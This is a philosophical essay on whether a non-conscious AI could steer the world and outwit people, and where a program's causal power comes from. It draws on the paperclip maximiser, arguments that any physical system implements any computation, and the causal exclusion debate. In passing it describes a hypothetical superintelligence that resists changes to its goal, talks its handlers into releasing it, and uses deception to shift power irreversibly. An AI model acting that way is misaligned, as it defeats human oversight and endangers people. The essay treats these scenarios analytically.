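# Whether an AI system without consciousness could steer the world and outmanoeuvre people, and where its power would come from

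## The question and the terms it needs

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to show how much depends on the goals that programmers give a very capable machine. In his story, a well-meaning team designs the goal system wrongly. The machine turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists attempts to change its goal. Paperclips are a deliberately dull choice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that its goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

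The machine in the story is a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines by its performance, as an intellect that vastly outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Any system that performs this well qualifies, whether it runs on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. These skills also give it power over people. Bostrom thinks it could stop people from interfering or persuade them to support it. Even on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to release it. His account doesn't depend on the machine having experiences. He mentions them only in passing, when he remarks that the inner conscious life of such an intellect, "if it has one", may be quite different from ours.

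Suppose the AI system has no consciousness. Could it still do what Bostrom describes, and if so, where would its power come from? Machines do many things without anyone thinking they have feelings, which may suggest that it could. But some philosophers hold that a program is only an observer's interpretation of a physical process, and it is odd to think that an interpretation could consume planets.

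### The exchange that raised the puzzle

The oddity came up in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. *A Rationale for the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings* argued there that an agent without experience can matter for its own sake, because it has aims of its own. Pumo, who gives no other name, wrote the essay. Chase Carter edited it and posted it on 4 July 2024 for the forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week 2024*, under the title "On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)".

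One of the comments below it came from algekalipso, the forum name of Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute. The puzzle comes from the first of his several objections. He holds that whatever is real has "frame invariance", meaning that it is there whichever description or point of view one adopts. In his view, experiences have this property but algorithms don't, because algorithms only look real to the experiencing minds that interpret some process as running them. He concludes that an algorithm has no real goals, although people find it useful to model it as if it had.

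Pumo thought the objection rested on the idea that one can read almost any algorithm into almost any physical process, even a shaken bag of popcorn. He granted that this is a strong argument against the view that running the right algorithm is enough for experience. But he asked how a mere interpretation could keep steering reality into very specific states and even outsmart conscious minds, when the popcorn poses no threat to anyone. He added that if a paperclip maximiser began to consume star systems, any clever enough alien could work out its goal without interpreting things as we do.

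He also sketched an answer. He suggested that agency is mainly a physical matter, in which information in a system models the world and the model causes changes in matter and energy. A book of instructions for intelligent behaviour does nothing on the shelf, but once somebody carries the instructions out, the world changes in the way they prescribe. The algorithm is therefore necessary for agency but not sufficient.

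Pumo's question does not refute the objection. The critic can reply that the physical process is real and its effects consume the star systems, while only the algorithm depends on an observer's interpretation. He seems to need some such reply, because he ends the same comment by warning that systems without experience might, through their cunning and capacity for deception, shift the balance of power irreversibly. algekalipso and Pumo and Carter thus agree that a non-conscious machine could be formidable. They disagree about what in it counts as a goal, and about whether the program or only the physics produces the machine's effects.

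### Three questions in one

It helps to pull apart what the exchange runs together.

One question is whether a non-conscious system can steer the world and outmanoeuvre people. Here, a system steers if it brings about a narrow range of outcomes from many starting points, and does so again after disturbances. It outmanoeuvres people if it steers towards an outcome they are trying to prevent. Influence through other people also counts. Otherwise, Bostrom's machine, confined to a text channel, would have no power until its release. The question is about what happens, so observation could in principle settle it.

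Whether an AI could outmanoeuvre people is a separate question from where its power would come from. Two observers can agree on every move a chess computer makes, and that it wins, but disagree about whether the program explains the win or the currents and transistors do, with "the program" as a convenient label. The objection about frame invariance concerns the second question, so even if it is sound, it does not make people any safer from such an AI.

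A machine could steer successfully without outsiders being able to tell its goal from what it does. It might reliably produce an outcome so intricate, or so far from anything people care about, that no observer recognises it as one outcome. Conversely, anyone can see that a weak chess program is aiming for checkmate, even though it loses. Pumo's alien has an easy case, because a growing heap of paperclips is a very plain sign of a goal.

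### A robot on a grid

The terms are easier to define for a much smaller machine, such as a robot on a board of 10 by 10 squares, with columns and rows numbered from 1 to 10. At each step the robot can move one square up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The square at column 8, row 3 is marked, and the robot heads for that square and stays there until somebody moves it. The shortest route from column *x*, row *y* takes |*x* − 8| + |*y* − 3| moves, which is 14 from the farthest corner and 6.2 on average over all hundred squares. If someone lifts the robot off the board halfway and sets it down elsewhere, it heads for the marked square from there.

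Two different designs would produce this behaviour. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* takes the distinction between them from research on learning. Under habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, and it repeats them. A robot of this kind needs only a table with the best move for each of the hundred squares. Under goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to calculate what to do. A robot of this kind has a map of the board and a value for each square.

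As long as the mark stays put, an observer can't tell the two robots apart. Suppose each robot starts at column 5, row 5, and the mark moves to column 2, row 9. Once the robot with the map has registered the new position, it reaches the mark in seven moves. The robot with the table walks five moves to column 8, row 3, where the mark used to be, and stops there. It will keep doing this until it learns a new table.

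### What experience is, and what it is not

A system has phenomenal consciousness, or experience, if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. "Consciousness" has this meaning throughout unless another sense is named, and a non-conscious system is one with no experience, whatever it says about itself. People often treat three other things as if they were experience, and the robot example shows how easily a system could have them without it.

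Intelligence is how well a system does across a range of tasks. The robot with the map is slightly more intelligent than the robot with the table, because it copes when the mark moves. Self-monitoring is keeping track of one's own states and using the record. A robot monitors itself if it counts its failed moves and makes a new plan when its wheels slip. Self-report is output about one's own states. A robot would produce it if a loudspeaker announced "I can feel the floor" at every step. An engineer could add all of this in an afternoon without giving anyone a reason to think the robot feels something.

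Some theories of consciousness tie experience to one of these, most often to a rich form of self-monitoring. They may be right, but that is a claim about the world that needs an argument, so it should not be settled by definition.

Self-reports of consciousness deserve the most caution because they are the easiest evidence to get. Pumo and Carter discuss philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly as people do but have no experience. A zombie would say with apparent conviction that it is conscious, so the claim can't distinguish a conscious being from a zombie. Denials are no better as evidence. Pumo and Carter also mention developers who train language models not to make claims about inner experience, and a denial from such a model is evidence of that training.

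### Thin and thick agency

The word "agent" causes as much trouble as "conscious". In a thin sense, an agent is anything that selects actions for their effects. Pumo and Carter imagine a rock that dodges a person's hammer, anticipates where the person will step next, and closes in to kill. If an instrument showed that the rock had no more experience than any other rock, the person would gain nothing by insisting that it does not really want to kill. For readers who think that wanting must involve a feeling, they suggest "intend" instead, in a sense that does not imply feeling.

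Dung defines the thin sense more carefully as minimal goal-directedness. A system must aim for certain states in many different situations and seek to maintain them when something disturbs them. "Aims for" means that attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because although it gives correct answers, it doesn't keep seeking out any state, and supposing that it wants to be right doesn't help anyone predict what it does. Both designs of the robot qualify while the mark stays where it is, but once the mark moves, only the design with the map can still be predicted by assuming that it aims for the marked square.

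Dung adds that this kind of goal-directedness is an objective pattern in behaviour and doesn't depend on an interpreter. He disagrees here with algekalipso, who also finds it useful to describe algorithms as having goals. They differ over what makes the description useful. If independent observers who start from different squares keep using it to predict correctly where the robot will end up, something about the robot presumably explains their success.

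Thick agency is acting for reasons and being answerable for what one does. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires. Patrick Butlin, whose view Dung discusses, thinks that a learning system with a map of its situation already acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its moves. The second robot would come close to meeting this standard. Dung also requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or revise them. He assumes that a system could have all this without experience, but acknowledges that the assumption is controversial and the question remains open.

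Carissa Véliz, a philosopher writing in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that a system without consciousness cannot be a moral agent. She says that one must know pain from experience to understand what it means to inflict it. For an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The algorithm does not value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons, and nobody can hold it to account. Even if she is right, a weighted list of outcomes is all that the paperclip maximiser needs to rank its options and take the one that yields the most paperclips. Her conclusion bears on whether anyone could blame the machine and does not reduce the damage it could do.

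A system needs only thin agency to steer the world and outmanoeuvre people. It also needs only thin agency to deceive, if deception means causing a false belief because the false belief helps. An observer can identify a system's goal from outside by finding which outcome its choices favour, without asking whether the system would endorse that outcome on reflection. The question of where its power comes from also requires only the thin sense of agency when it concerns causes. It requires the thick sense if the question is whether the power is the machine's own, meaning that responsibility rests with the machine and does not pass back to the people who built it.

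Thick agency could still matter in one way. A machine that has to outwit people over years might need to examine and correct its own reasons, and that ability might require experience. This would be a discovery about what large-scale steering requires, since it doesn't follow from the meaning of "agent".

### Why the question starts with "if"

The question is what follows if a system lacks experience. It does not assume that any particular system lacks it, and whether any present AI system is conscious is a separate dispute.

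The question supposes a system without consciousness mainly because there is no generally accepted test for consciousness. People know their own experience directly and infer everyone else's, and that inference is weaker the less a system resembles a human. If an assessment of what a machine can do had to wait for agreement on what it feels, it would never start. An assessor can instead suppose that the machine feels nothing, then ask what would change if that were false. *Principles for AI Welfare Research*, an essay on how to study which beings have moral standing, also lists agency without consciousness as a separate possibility.

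The idea of a non-sentient agent is coherent for thin agency, because the robot on the grid meets the definition and few people would say that it feels anything. When algekalipso calls non-sentient agency an oxymoron, he may have a case for thick agency, and Véliz's argument would support him on moral agency. A weaker objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that every system clever enough to outmanoeuvre humanity may in fact be conscious, a possibility Pumo himself allows for. If so, the non-conscious paperclip maximiser would be a coherent idea with no possible examples, and conclusions about it would matter less in practice.

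The "if" also rules out two quick inferences. Beating a person does not by itself show that a machine is conscious. Nor can we conclude that a program cannot be dangerous just because it feels and wants nothing. The second mistake is more serious, because it moves from a claim about experience to a claim about effects without an argument. Such an argument would have to name an ability that the machine needs to steer the world and show that nothing without experience can have it.

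## Telling a controller from an arbitrary reading of a physical process

algekalipso's objection, that algorithms look real only to the minds that interpret some process as running them, draws on an older argument. Philosophers call it the triviality argument. Given a free choice of mapping, almost any physical process implements almost any computation, so anyone who says that a machine runs a certain program has told us next to nothing about the machine. If that is right, the robot on the grid runs its route-finding program in no deeper sense than a rock does.

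Implementation is the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out. On the usual account, a mapping assigns a program state to each physical state of the system. The system implements the program if, whenever it moves from one physical state to the next, the program's rules lead from the program state assigned to the first to the one assigned to the second. The dispute is over which mappings should count.

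### From Putnam's rock to a bag of popcorn

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument its best-known form in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers reconstructs it step by step before answering it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

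Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can group the rock's physical states by minute, calling the group for the first minute s1, the group for the second s2, and so on to s7. We then define a new state *a*, which the rock is in whenever its physical state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7, and a new state *b*, which covers s2, s4 and s6. The rock therefore goes through *abababa*, and if we map *a* to A and *b* to B, this matches the automaton's sequence, ABABABA. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of a rock or of this particular automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings implements every automaton of this sort.

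John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out that if such claims are true and the right functional organisation is enough for a mind, then the rock has a mind, and each human brain, which would implement infinitely many organisations at once, should have all possible minds. Searle wanted to show that symbols and rules are not part of physics. According to *Searle's Argument*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, he starts from the claim that if many different materials can run a program, then anything can. That inference is doubtful. Nobody has used a wall as a word processor, and the fact that valves and transistors can both run one does not show that plaster can.

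The popcorn example comes from Michael Edward Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, in a passage that Pumo quoted in the forum exchange. Under some interpretations, shaking a bag of popcorn simulates a person being tortured, and under others it doesn't. Johnson thinks that a computationalist, who holds that the right computation is enough for experience, cannot say whether anyone suffered, because there is no principled way to work out which computations a physical system performs. His worry is partly about ethics. In *Against Functionalism* (2017), he complains that functionalism makes it impossible to define suffering in a way that could settle disagreements.

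### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Lerchner argues that symbolic computation is a description of a physical process and depends on somebody who makes the description. He calls this person the mapmaker, because "observer" sounds too passive. The mapmaker is a living agent with experiences. For example, it extracts a stable concept of red from many experiences of red things, then attaches a physical token to that concept, such as a pattern of voltages in a machine. The concept and its link to the voltages exist in the mapmaker, not in the machine.

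Lerchner separates two processes that he thinks people confuse. In discretisation, a system settles into a stable state through physics alone, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. In alphabetisation, a person, the "mapmaker", assigns such states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically changes the wire but not the state of the program, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the steps of a computation depend on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics. Similarly, he argues, an analogue clock's gears turn whether or not anyone looks, but they show three o'clock only to someone who reads them that way.

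Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret the voltages, the sequence is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock market prices. If someone divides the voltages more coarsely or more finely, it may be noise. Nothing in the voltages favours one key over the others, so Lerchner concludes that no computation belongs to the device itself.

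His target is machine consciousness. He argues that if computation presupposes an experiencing mapmaker, it cannot produce experience. But he expects highly capable artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a sophisticated tool without sentience, and he attributes all of its effects to the physical states in the chip. On his view, a paperclip maximiser could still consume star systems.

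The melody example proves less than it seems to, because it concerns a single sequence played once, and a single sequence fits many descriptions. Reading each voltage as a price instead of a note also changes only the names, since both readings preserve the way each state depends on what came before. If pressing a button would have changed the voltage, it would have changed the note under one reading and the price under the other.

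### What a mapping has to get right

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only happened to go from *a* to *b*. To implement the automaton, it would have to go to *b* however it had got into *a*. If a warm draught had reached the rock at 12:03, it might have been in a state that Putnam's definitions don't cover. Most automata also have rules that a given run never uses, such as one leading from C to D, and Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to these. Putnam has matched the list of states on one run, which Chalmers calls a trace, and any number of machines could share it.

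This reply is good but incomplete, as Chalmers shows by repairing Putnam's argument. The repair needs a rock that contains a clock, a part that steps through a sequence of states regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. A scratch on the surface could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's successive states to the successive states of the automaton's run. If that run leaves out a state, we map the clock's starting state with the dial at 2 to the missing state and continue from there, using further dial settings until every state of the automaton is covered. Each transition is now reliable, including those that never occurred, so a rock with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to matter, because each state has exactly one successor and the machine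 can do little more than step through a fixed sequence.

Inputs make the requirement much harder to meet. The grid robot's next move depends on where it is, so a single state of its program can lead to different moves. The clock fails the requirement because it ticks on in the same way whatever happens around it. But Chalmers finds one more repair, which is to give a system a dial and a memory that records every input it has ever received. If the system already produces the right outputs for all inputs, it then counts as implementing every automaton with those outputs. A device that always prints zero would then implement a program that tests whether a number is prime and prints zero whatever the answer. That is a strange result for anyone who cares which program a system runs. But the repair works only for a system that already responds correctly to every input, which is most of what we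 want to know when we ask about control.

To rule out the zero-printer, Chalmers treats a program's state as a list of components and requires each one to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must also depend on one another in the same way the components do. In the grid robot, one region would hold the column and another the row, and the motor command would depend on both. A memory that only logs inputs is not organised this way, and very few physical systems have the organisation a complicated program requires.

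The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini goes further and tries to define computation without any appeal to what the symbols mean. On his account, what a state does in the mechanism determines which computational state it is. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, illustrate this with a transistor. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, and engineers choose the threshold between high and low. Once they have chosen it, the device determines whether a given voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or stores a bit. The gates would switch the same way if everyone called the high voltage "0".

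In answer to Piccinini, Lerchner accepts that a mechanism can have stable states but says that someone outside it still has to group them into a finite alphabet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend him on this point in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that the physical facts alone do not determine what counts as one state, where the system ends, or how to map it onto a program.

Ma and Kanai reply that these critics treat three separate tasks as one. The first, naming the states, is arbitrary. The second, dividing the system into variables, also involves choices, but disturbing the system experimentally can show that a choice was bad, because the dependencies it predicts don't appear. The third is to find the level of detail at which the system's own behaviour is organised, and measures exist for this, based on how well interventions on the system's states distinguish its later states. Ma and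 Kanai grant that many computations fit a single trajectory, but argue that far fewer fit a working mechanism, which is an organised space of possible trajectories.

Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument about control. Somebody does have to decide whether the robot includes its battery, but the robot reaches column 8, row 3 either way. That decision doesn't change any prediction about the robot's path, so it can't be what makes the robot's control real.

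### When every network runs every algorithm

A more exact version of these replies comes from research on artificial neural networks, where an experimenter can read and alter every internal value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the physical system and the program as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The program is an abstraction of the system if

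τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*ω*₍*ᵢ*₎).

Here L is the system and H the program, *i* is a manipulation of the system, and ω(*i*) is the matching manipulation of the program. "Run" gives the result, and τ translates results from voltages into the program's terms. Suppose an experimenter forces the robot's column register to the voltages that stand for column 9. The matching manipulation sets "column" to 9 in the program, which then outputs a command to move left, towards column 8. The equation holds if the real motors turn left. The program counts as an abstraction of the system only if the equation holds for every manipulation in the agreed range.

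Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to detect whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of triangles matches a pair of circles, for example, because the objects within each pair are alike. An obvious method is to compare the members of each pair and then compare the results. Geiger and colleagues could not find groups of neurons that represented the intermediate steps, but they found the steps after rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activity. Some translation between neurons and steps is evidently necessary, since networks spread information across many neurons.

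The triviality argument returns in a stronger form if any translation is allowed. Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and co-workers that every neural network then implements every algorithm, under mild conditions. The network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers must transform their inputs roughly one-to-one. The theorem is more troubling than Putnam's rock because these mappings also hold for cases that did not occur and for manipulations of the parts.

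Restricting the permitted translations, for instance to linear ones such as the rotation above, blocks the result. A linear translation only stretches, rotates or mixes the coordinates, so little of an algorithm can be hidden in it. There is also some reason to think that the rest of a network can easily use whatever is linearly readable. But researchers have found small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, and a rule that allowed only linear translations would miss them.

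Geiger and colleagues leave the restriction out of their definition of implementation. They are inclined to accept the contrived mappings as implementations in a minimal sense, and deny only that these mappings explain much. They argue that a good explanation should help someone predict what the system will do in new cases, and that a mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations and could predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar variants of a task, such as comparing prices after a change of currency.

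The theorem also requires that the network already solve the task, which is the condition that matters most here. Even this form of the triviality argument therefore does not remove the difference between success and failure. It may show that an engineer cannot say which algorithm a successful robot runs, but it gives no way to make a bag of popcorn find the marked square.

### Forty bits of popcorn

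A run of the grid robot helps show where the information in an arbitrary reading comes from. The robot starts at column 1, row 10 and takes 14 moves to reach the marked square at column 8, row 3. Someone then lifts it to column 5, row 6, and it takes six more moves to get back. Each move was one of four possible moves and takes two bits to record, so recording all 20 takes 40 bits.

Someone could film a bag of popcorn being shaken, pick out 20 frames, all different, and write a key in which frame 1 means "right", frame 2 means "right", and so on through the robot's 20 moves. The popcorn has carried out the robot's run under this key. But all 40 bits are in the key, and whoever wrote it had to watch the robot first or work out the route some other way.

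Manheim's *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes this point in general. It argues that locating the computation in the rock is misleading, because somebody has to perform the computation elsewhere to build the mapping. The whole numbers would serve just as well as a rock. In the discussion, Manheim allowed that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word for the broader claim that nobody can know what is computing. One commenter objected that the mapping is inert and comes afterwards, and that a brain doesn't need anyone to write one before it can think. This objection has some force on whether the popcorn feels anything, but none on what the popcorn can bring about.

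If the robot starts somewhere new, the key is useless. The old film still gives the old route, and a fresh shake produces frames that the key does not list. A key fixed in advance for all possible frames would almost never work either. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, and 68,640 of them take the shortest way on both legs of the run. If the popcorn's frames amount to random moves, they would produce one of those 68,640 about once in 16 million attempts.

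Suppose, by contrast, that we read the robot's circuits, and that eleven of the 1,024 wires on its control board carry the relevant information: four for the column, four for the row and three for the motor command, which must include "stay". Naming a wire takes 10 bits and specifying which voltage counts as 1 takes one more, so the eleven wires take 121 bits. The robot's rule is to correct its column first and then its row until it stands on the marked square. Describing that rule takes about as many bits again, which brings the whole reading to about 240 bits.

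The popcorn key is much shorter for a single run, so anyone who compared the two on one run would pick the wrong candidate. After six runs of 20 moves, the popcorn keys add up to the same length as the reading of the robot. After a hundred runs, the popcorn needs 4,000 bits of keys, while the reading of the robot still takes 240 bits and covers all hundred squares. That reading also lets an observer predict the robot's moves.

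Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses the same contrast to separate memorising from knowing. A system memorises if its description must grow with the number of different outputs it gives, and knows a domain if its description stays fixed while the outputs multiply without limit. Choi applies this to systems, but it works for readings too. A table storing one reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could therefore write out keys in advance for a machine that copes with open-ended situations.

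An interpreter could instead put the rule itself into the key, so that each frame is read as a move one square closer to column 8, row 3, whatever the popcorn looks like. This key has a fixed length and works from every starting position. But the key is then the controller, and it would work just as well with a brick in place of the popcorn.

### Testing a given system

To find out whether a system controls something or whether somebody has merely read control into it, an assessor can proceed as follows.

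1. Write the reading down before the trial. It should say which physical states count as which, what the system will do in each, and over what range of situations.
2. Start the system from situations that played no part in devising the reading, disturb it halfway, and compare what it does with the prediction.
3. Alter an internal state that the reading identifies. If the robot stands in column 5 and someone forces its column register to 9, it should move left, away from the mark.
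4. Swap the process for something irrelevant and keep the reading. If the predictions are as good as before, the interpreter was doing the work.

A recording is the easiest thing to mistake for a controller. A wind-up toy can make the same motions as the robot on one run, and Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life would go through the same sequence of states as he does. But both stop matching what they copy as soon as somebody changes the starting conditions.

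The opposite mistake is to give up too early, after one reading fails. Geiger and colleagues looked for the steps of the comparison among groups of neurons and found none, yet the network was still solving its task. A failed prediction is evidence against the reading it came from, but another reading may be better. Until someone finds a better one, the assessor can check from outside whether the system keeps reaching the same outcome. That is enough to establish control, but not to explain how the system achieves it.

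Passing the test also shows control only within the range of conditions tested. An assessor who never moved the mark would correctly conclude that the robot with the table controls its position, but the robot would not follow the mark to a new place.

This partly answers Pumo's question about the paperclip maximiser. Someone could devise a key that interprets a shaken bag of popcorn as planning the conquest of a galaxy, but that would not produce any paperclips. With the maximiser, an observer could choose an interpretation first, then block one of its factories and predict that it will repair the factory or build another.

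### What this leaves open about experience

The test relies on what a system would do in situations that did not arise. It is much less clear whether experience could depend on such things. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a limited stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. If experience depends only on what actually happens during that stretch, the rock is again a candidate for having it.

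Chalmers credits a related puzzle to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose a conscious system has a part that happens to be idle, and a connection in that part is blocked. Nothing that actually occurs in the system changes, but some of what it would have done does, and so, by Chalmers's standard, does its computation. Maudlin thinks this could not alter or end the experience, and takes that as a reason to deny that the mind is based in computation. Chalmers grants that the argument needs separate treatment. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include the problem among 14 challenges to digital consciousness, and report that they disagree among themselves about how strong the challenges are.

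Control raises no such puzzle, because steering partly means what a system would have done from other starting points. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its heater on a warm afternoon, nothing in the room changes that day, but the thermostat has stopped controlling the temperature because it could no longer turn on the heater if the room got cold.

The triviality argument can therefore fail against claims about control and still succeed against the claim that computation is enough for experience. Ma and Kanai, who defend computation against the argument, offer their criteria only as necessary conditions and leave open which systems, if any, are conscious. Lerchner could accept every prediction about the robot and still hold that it feels nothing. An assessor who finds that a system passes the test can report that it controls its surroundings without siding with either Lerchner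 or Ma and Kanai.

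## Finding where a program's power over the world comes from

An assessor who finds that the grid robot really controls its position can still ask what gives it that control. An engineer would say that the program sends the robot to column 8, row 3. Lerchner would answer that voltages cause the movement and that "the program" is a description of them. He writes that even in a simulation of pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts.

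Lerchner distinguishes a symbol's vehicle, the physical state that carries it, from its content, which is what it stands for. In vehicle causality, a state brings about the next one through its physical properties, as one voltage brings about another. In content causality, a state would bring about the next one through its meaning. He thinks a computer has only vehicle causality, since its circuits would go through the same operations if the symbols referred to nothing.

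It is hard to dispute that a single logic gate switches because of the voltages at its inputs, whatever those voltages represent. A neuron likewise fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, whatever the firing is about. If the fact about gates shows that a program has no power over the world, the same fact about neurons would seem to show that nobody has ever eaten a peach because they wanted one.

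### Four premises about a peach

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this threat into the causal exclusion argument about human minds. *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument as four premises that each look plausible but apparently can't all be true. Its example is Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Each premise has a counterpart for the robot.

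| Premise | Jennie eats a peach | The robot moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Mental causation | Her desire causes her to eat | The state of its program causes the move |
| Physical completeness | Nerve signals and muscle contractions are enough to cause it | Voltages and currents are enough to cause it |
| Irreducibility | The desire is distinct from the nerve signals | The program state is distinct from the voltages |
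| Exclusion | An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time | The same |

The first premise is close to common sense. Philosophers also defend it by arguing that we couldn't hold anyone responsible for their actions if their reasons never caused anything. The second rests on the conservation laws of physics and on neuroscience's success in tracing behaviour to brain processes. The main argument for the third is that one mental state can take many physical forms. Hunger for fish corresponds to one pattern of brain activity in a human and another in a shark, so it can't be identical with either.

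The exclusion premise makes an exception for real coincidences, as when someone drops a lit match in a house at the moment lightning strikes it. Jennie's desire and her nerve signals don't occur together by coincidence, because the desire depends on the signals. So if the signals are enough to bring the peach to her mouth, the premise implies that her desire is not also a cause of the movement.

The argument does not depend on whether the higher-level state is conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to any state that we define by its role, such as a sleeping pill's property of being "dormitive", where the chemical alone seems to put the patient to sleep. It also discusses whether the argument extends to geology, biology and economics. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that programs cause things therefore has to explain why it doesn't also rule out beliefs, earthquakes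 and recessions as causes.

Giving up any one of the premises avoids the conclusion. Epiphenomenalists accept that desires cause no behaviour, and interactionist dualists deny that physical causes are sufficient. Kim rejected irreducibility, and held that Jennie's hunger on a given occasion is a physical event in her body and has all of that event's effects. Lerchner argues similarly about experience. Saying "I am in pain" moves air, so the pain can cause the report only if it is itself physical and able to do work. But an engineer can also say that the state of the robot's column register on a given occasion is a set of voltages and has all of their effects. The claim that experience has some further causal power that no register could have needs separate evidence.

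### What made the robot move right

The other response is to reject the exclusion premise. On this view, a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, and a sufficient condition may include many details that make no difference to it.

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies say that F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold. In all relevantly similar situations, G must be present whenever F is present, and absent whenever F is absent. Their example is a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. If a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers, the difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because a patient on 100 mg stays ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked.

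The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires, and he called this proportionality. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson was sufficient, so the exclusion principle would make crimson the cause and rule out redness. But the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too, and citing crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that it wouldn't have.

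James Woodward, who thinks of causes as things we could in principle manipulate, applied this reasoning to an experiment at Caltech. Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of individual spikes produce the same average rate. If the monkey had had the same intention with a slightly different pattern of spikes, it would still have reached for the same target, so the intention made the difference rather than the exact pattern.

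In one example, the grid robot stands at column 5, row 6. Its column register holds 0.2, 4.9, 0.1 and 4.8 volts, which engineers read as 0101, or 5, and its motor circuit receives the command "right". If the second voltage had been 4.7 instead of 4.9, the command would have been the same, so those exact voltages fail the second condition. That the register stood for column 5 fails it too, since the robot also goes right from columns 4 and 6. The cause that passes both conditions is that the register stood for a column below 8. Every such state produces "right", and columns 8, 9 and 10 produce something else.

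List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one. It happens when the effect would survive small changes in how the higher-level state is physically realised. A lower-level cause can also rule out a higher-level one. A pigeon trained to peck only at crimson pecks because the target is crimson, not because it is red. In the robot, suppose a faulty register has one voltage at the 2.5-volt threshold. It might produce "right" at 2.49 volts, where the register reads 0001, or column 1, and "left" at 2.51, where it reads 1001, or column 9. The engineer would then be correct to identify the voltage, not the program, as the cause. Finding which level holds the cause therefore requires testing each system by changing one level while holding the other steady.

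Kim replied that he meant causation as production, in which the cause generates the effect, a stronger relation than dependence between the two. List and Menzies complain that nobody has explained production clearly. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to get pregnant. Their reply overlooks that current from the battery drives the motor and the number 8 doesn't. The current explains what pushes the wheels, but to find out what would send the robot elsewhere, we have to look at the register.

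The philosophical dispute remains open. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account, develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, and questions their conclusion that the exclusion principle is false for difference-makers. If the principle did hold there, philosophers would have to choose which level to call the cause, but forcing the register to 9 would still send the robot left.

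### What set up the wiring

If a cause is something that makes a difference to the outcome, the program's states are causes, but this doesn't yet show that what they represent has any effect. If someone clamps the column register at 5 and carries the robot to column 9, the robot will move right, away from the mark. Once the voltages are fixed, its real position makes no difference to the next command. So for a single command, Lerchner is right that what the register represents adds nothing to what its voltages do.

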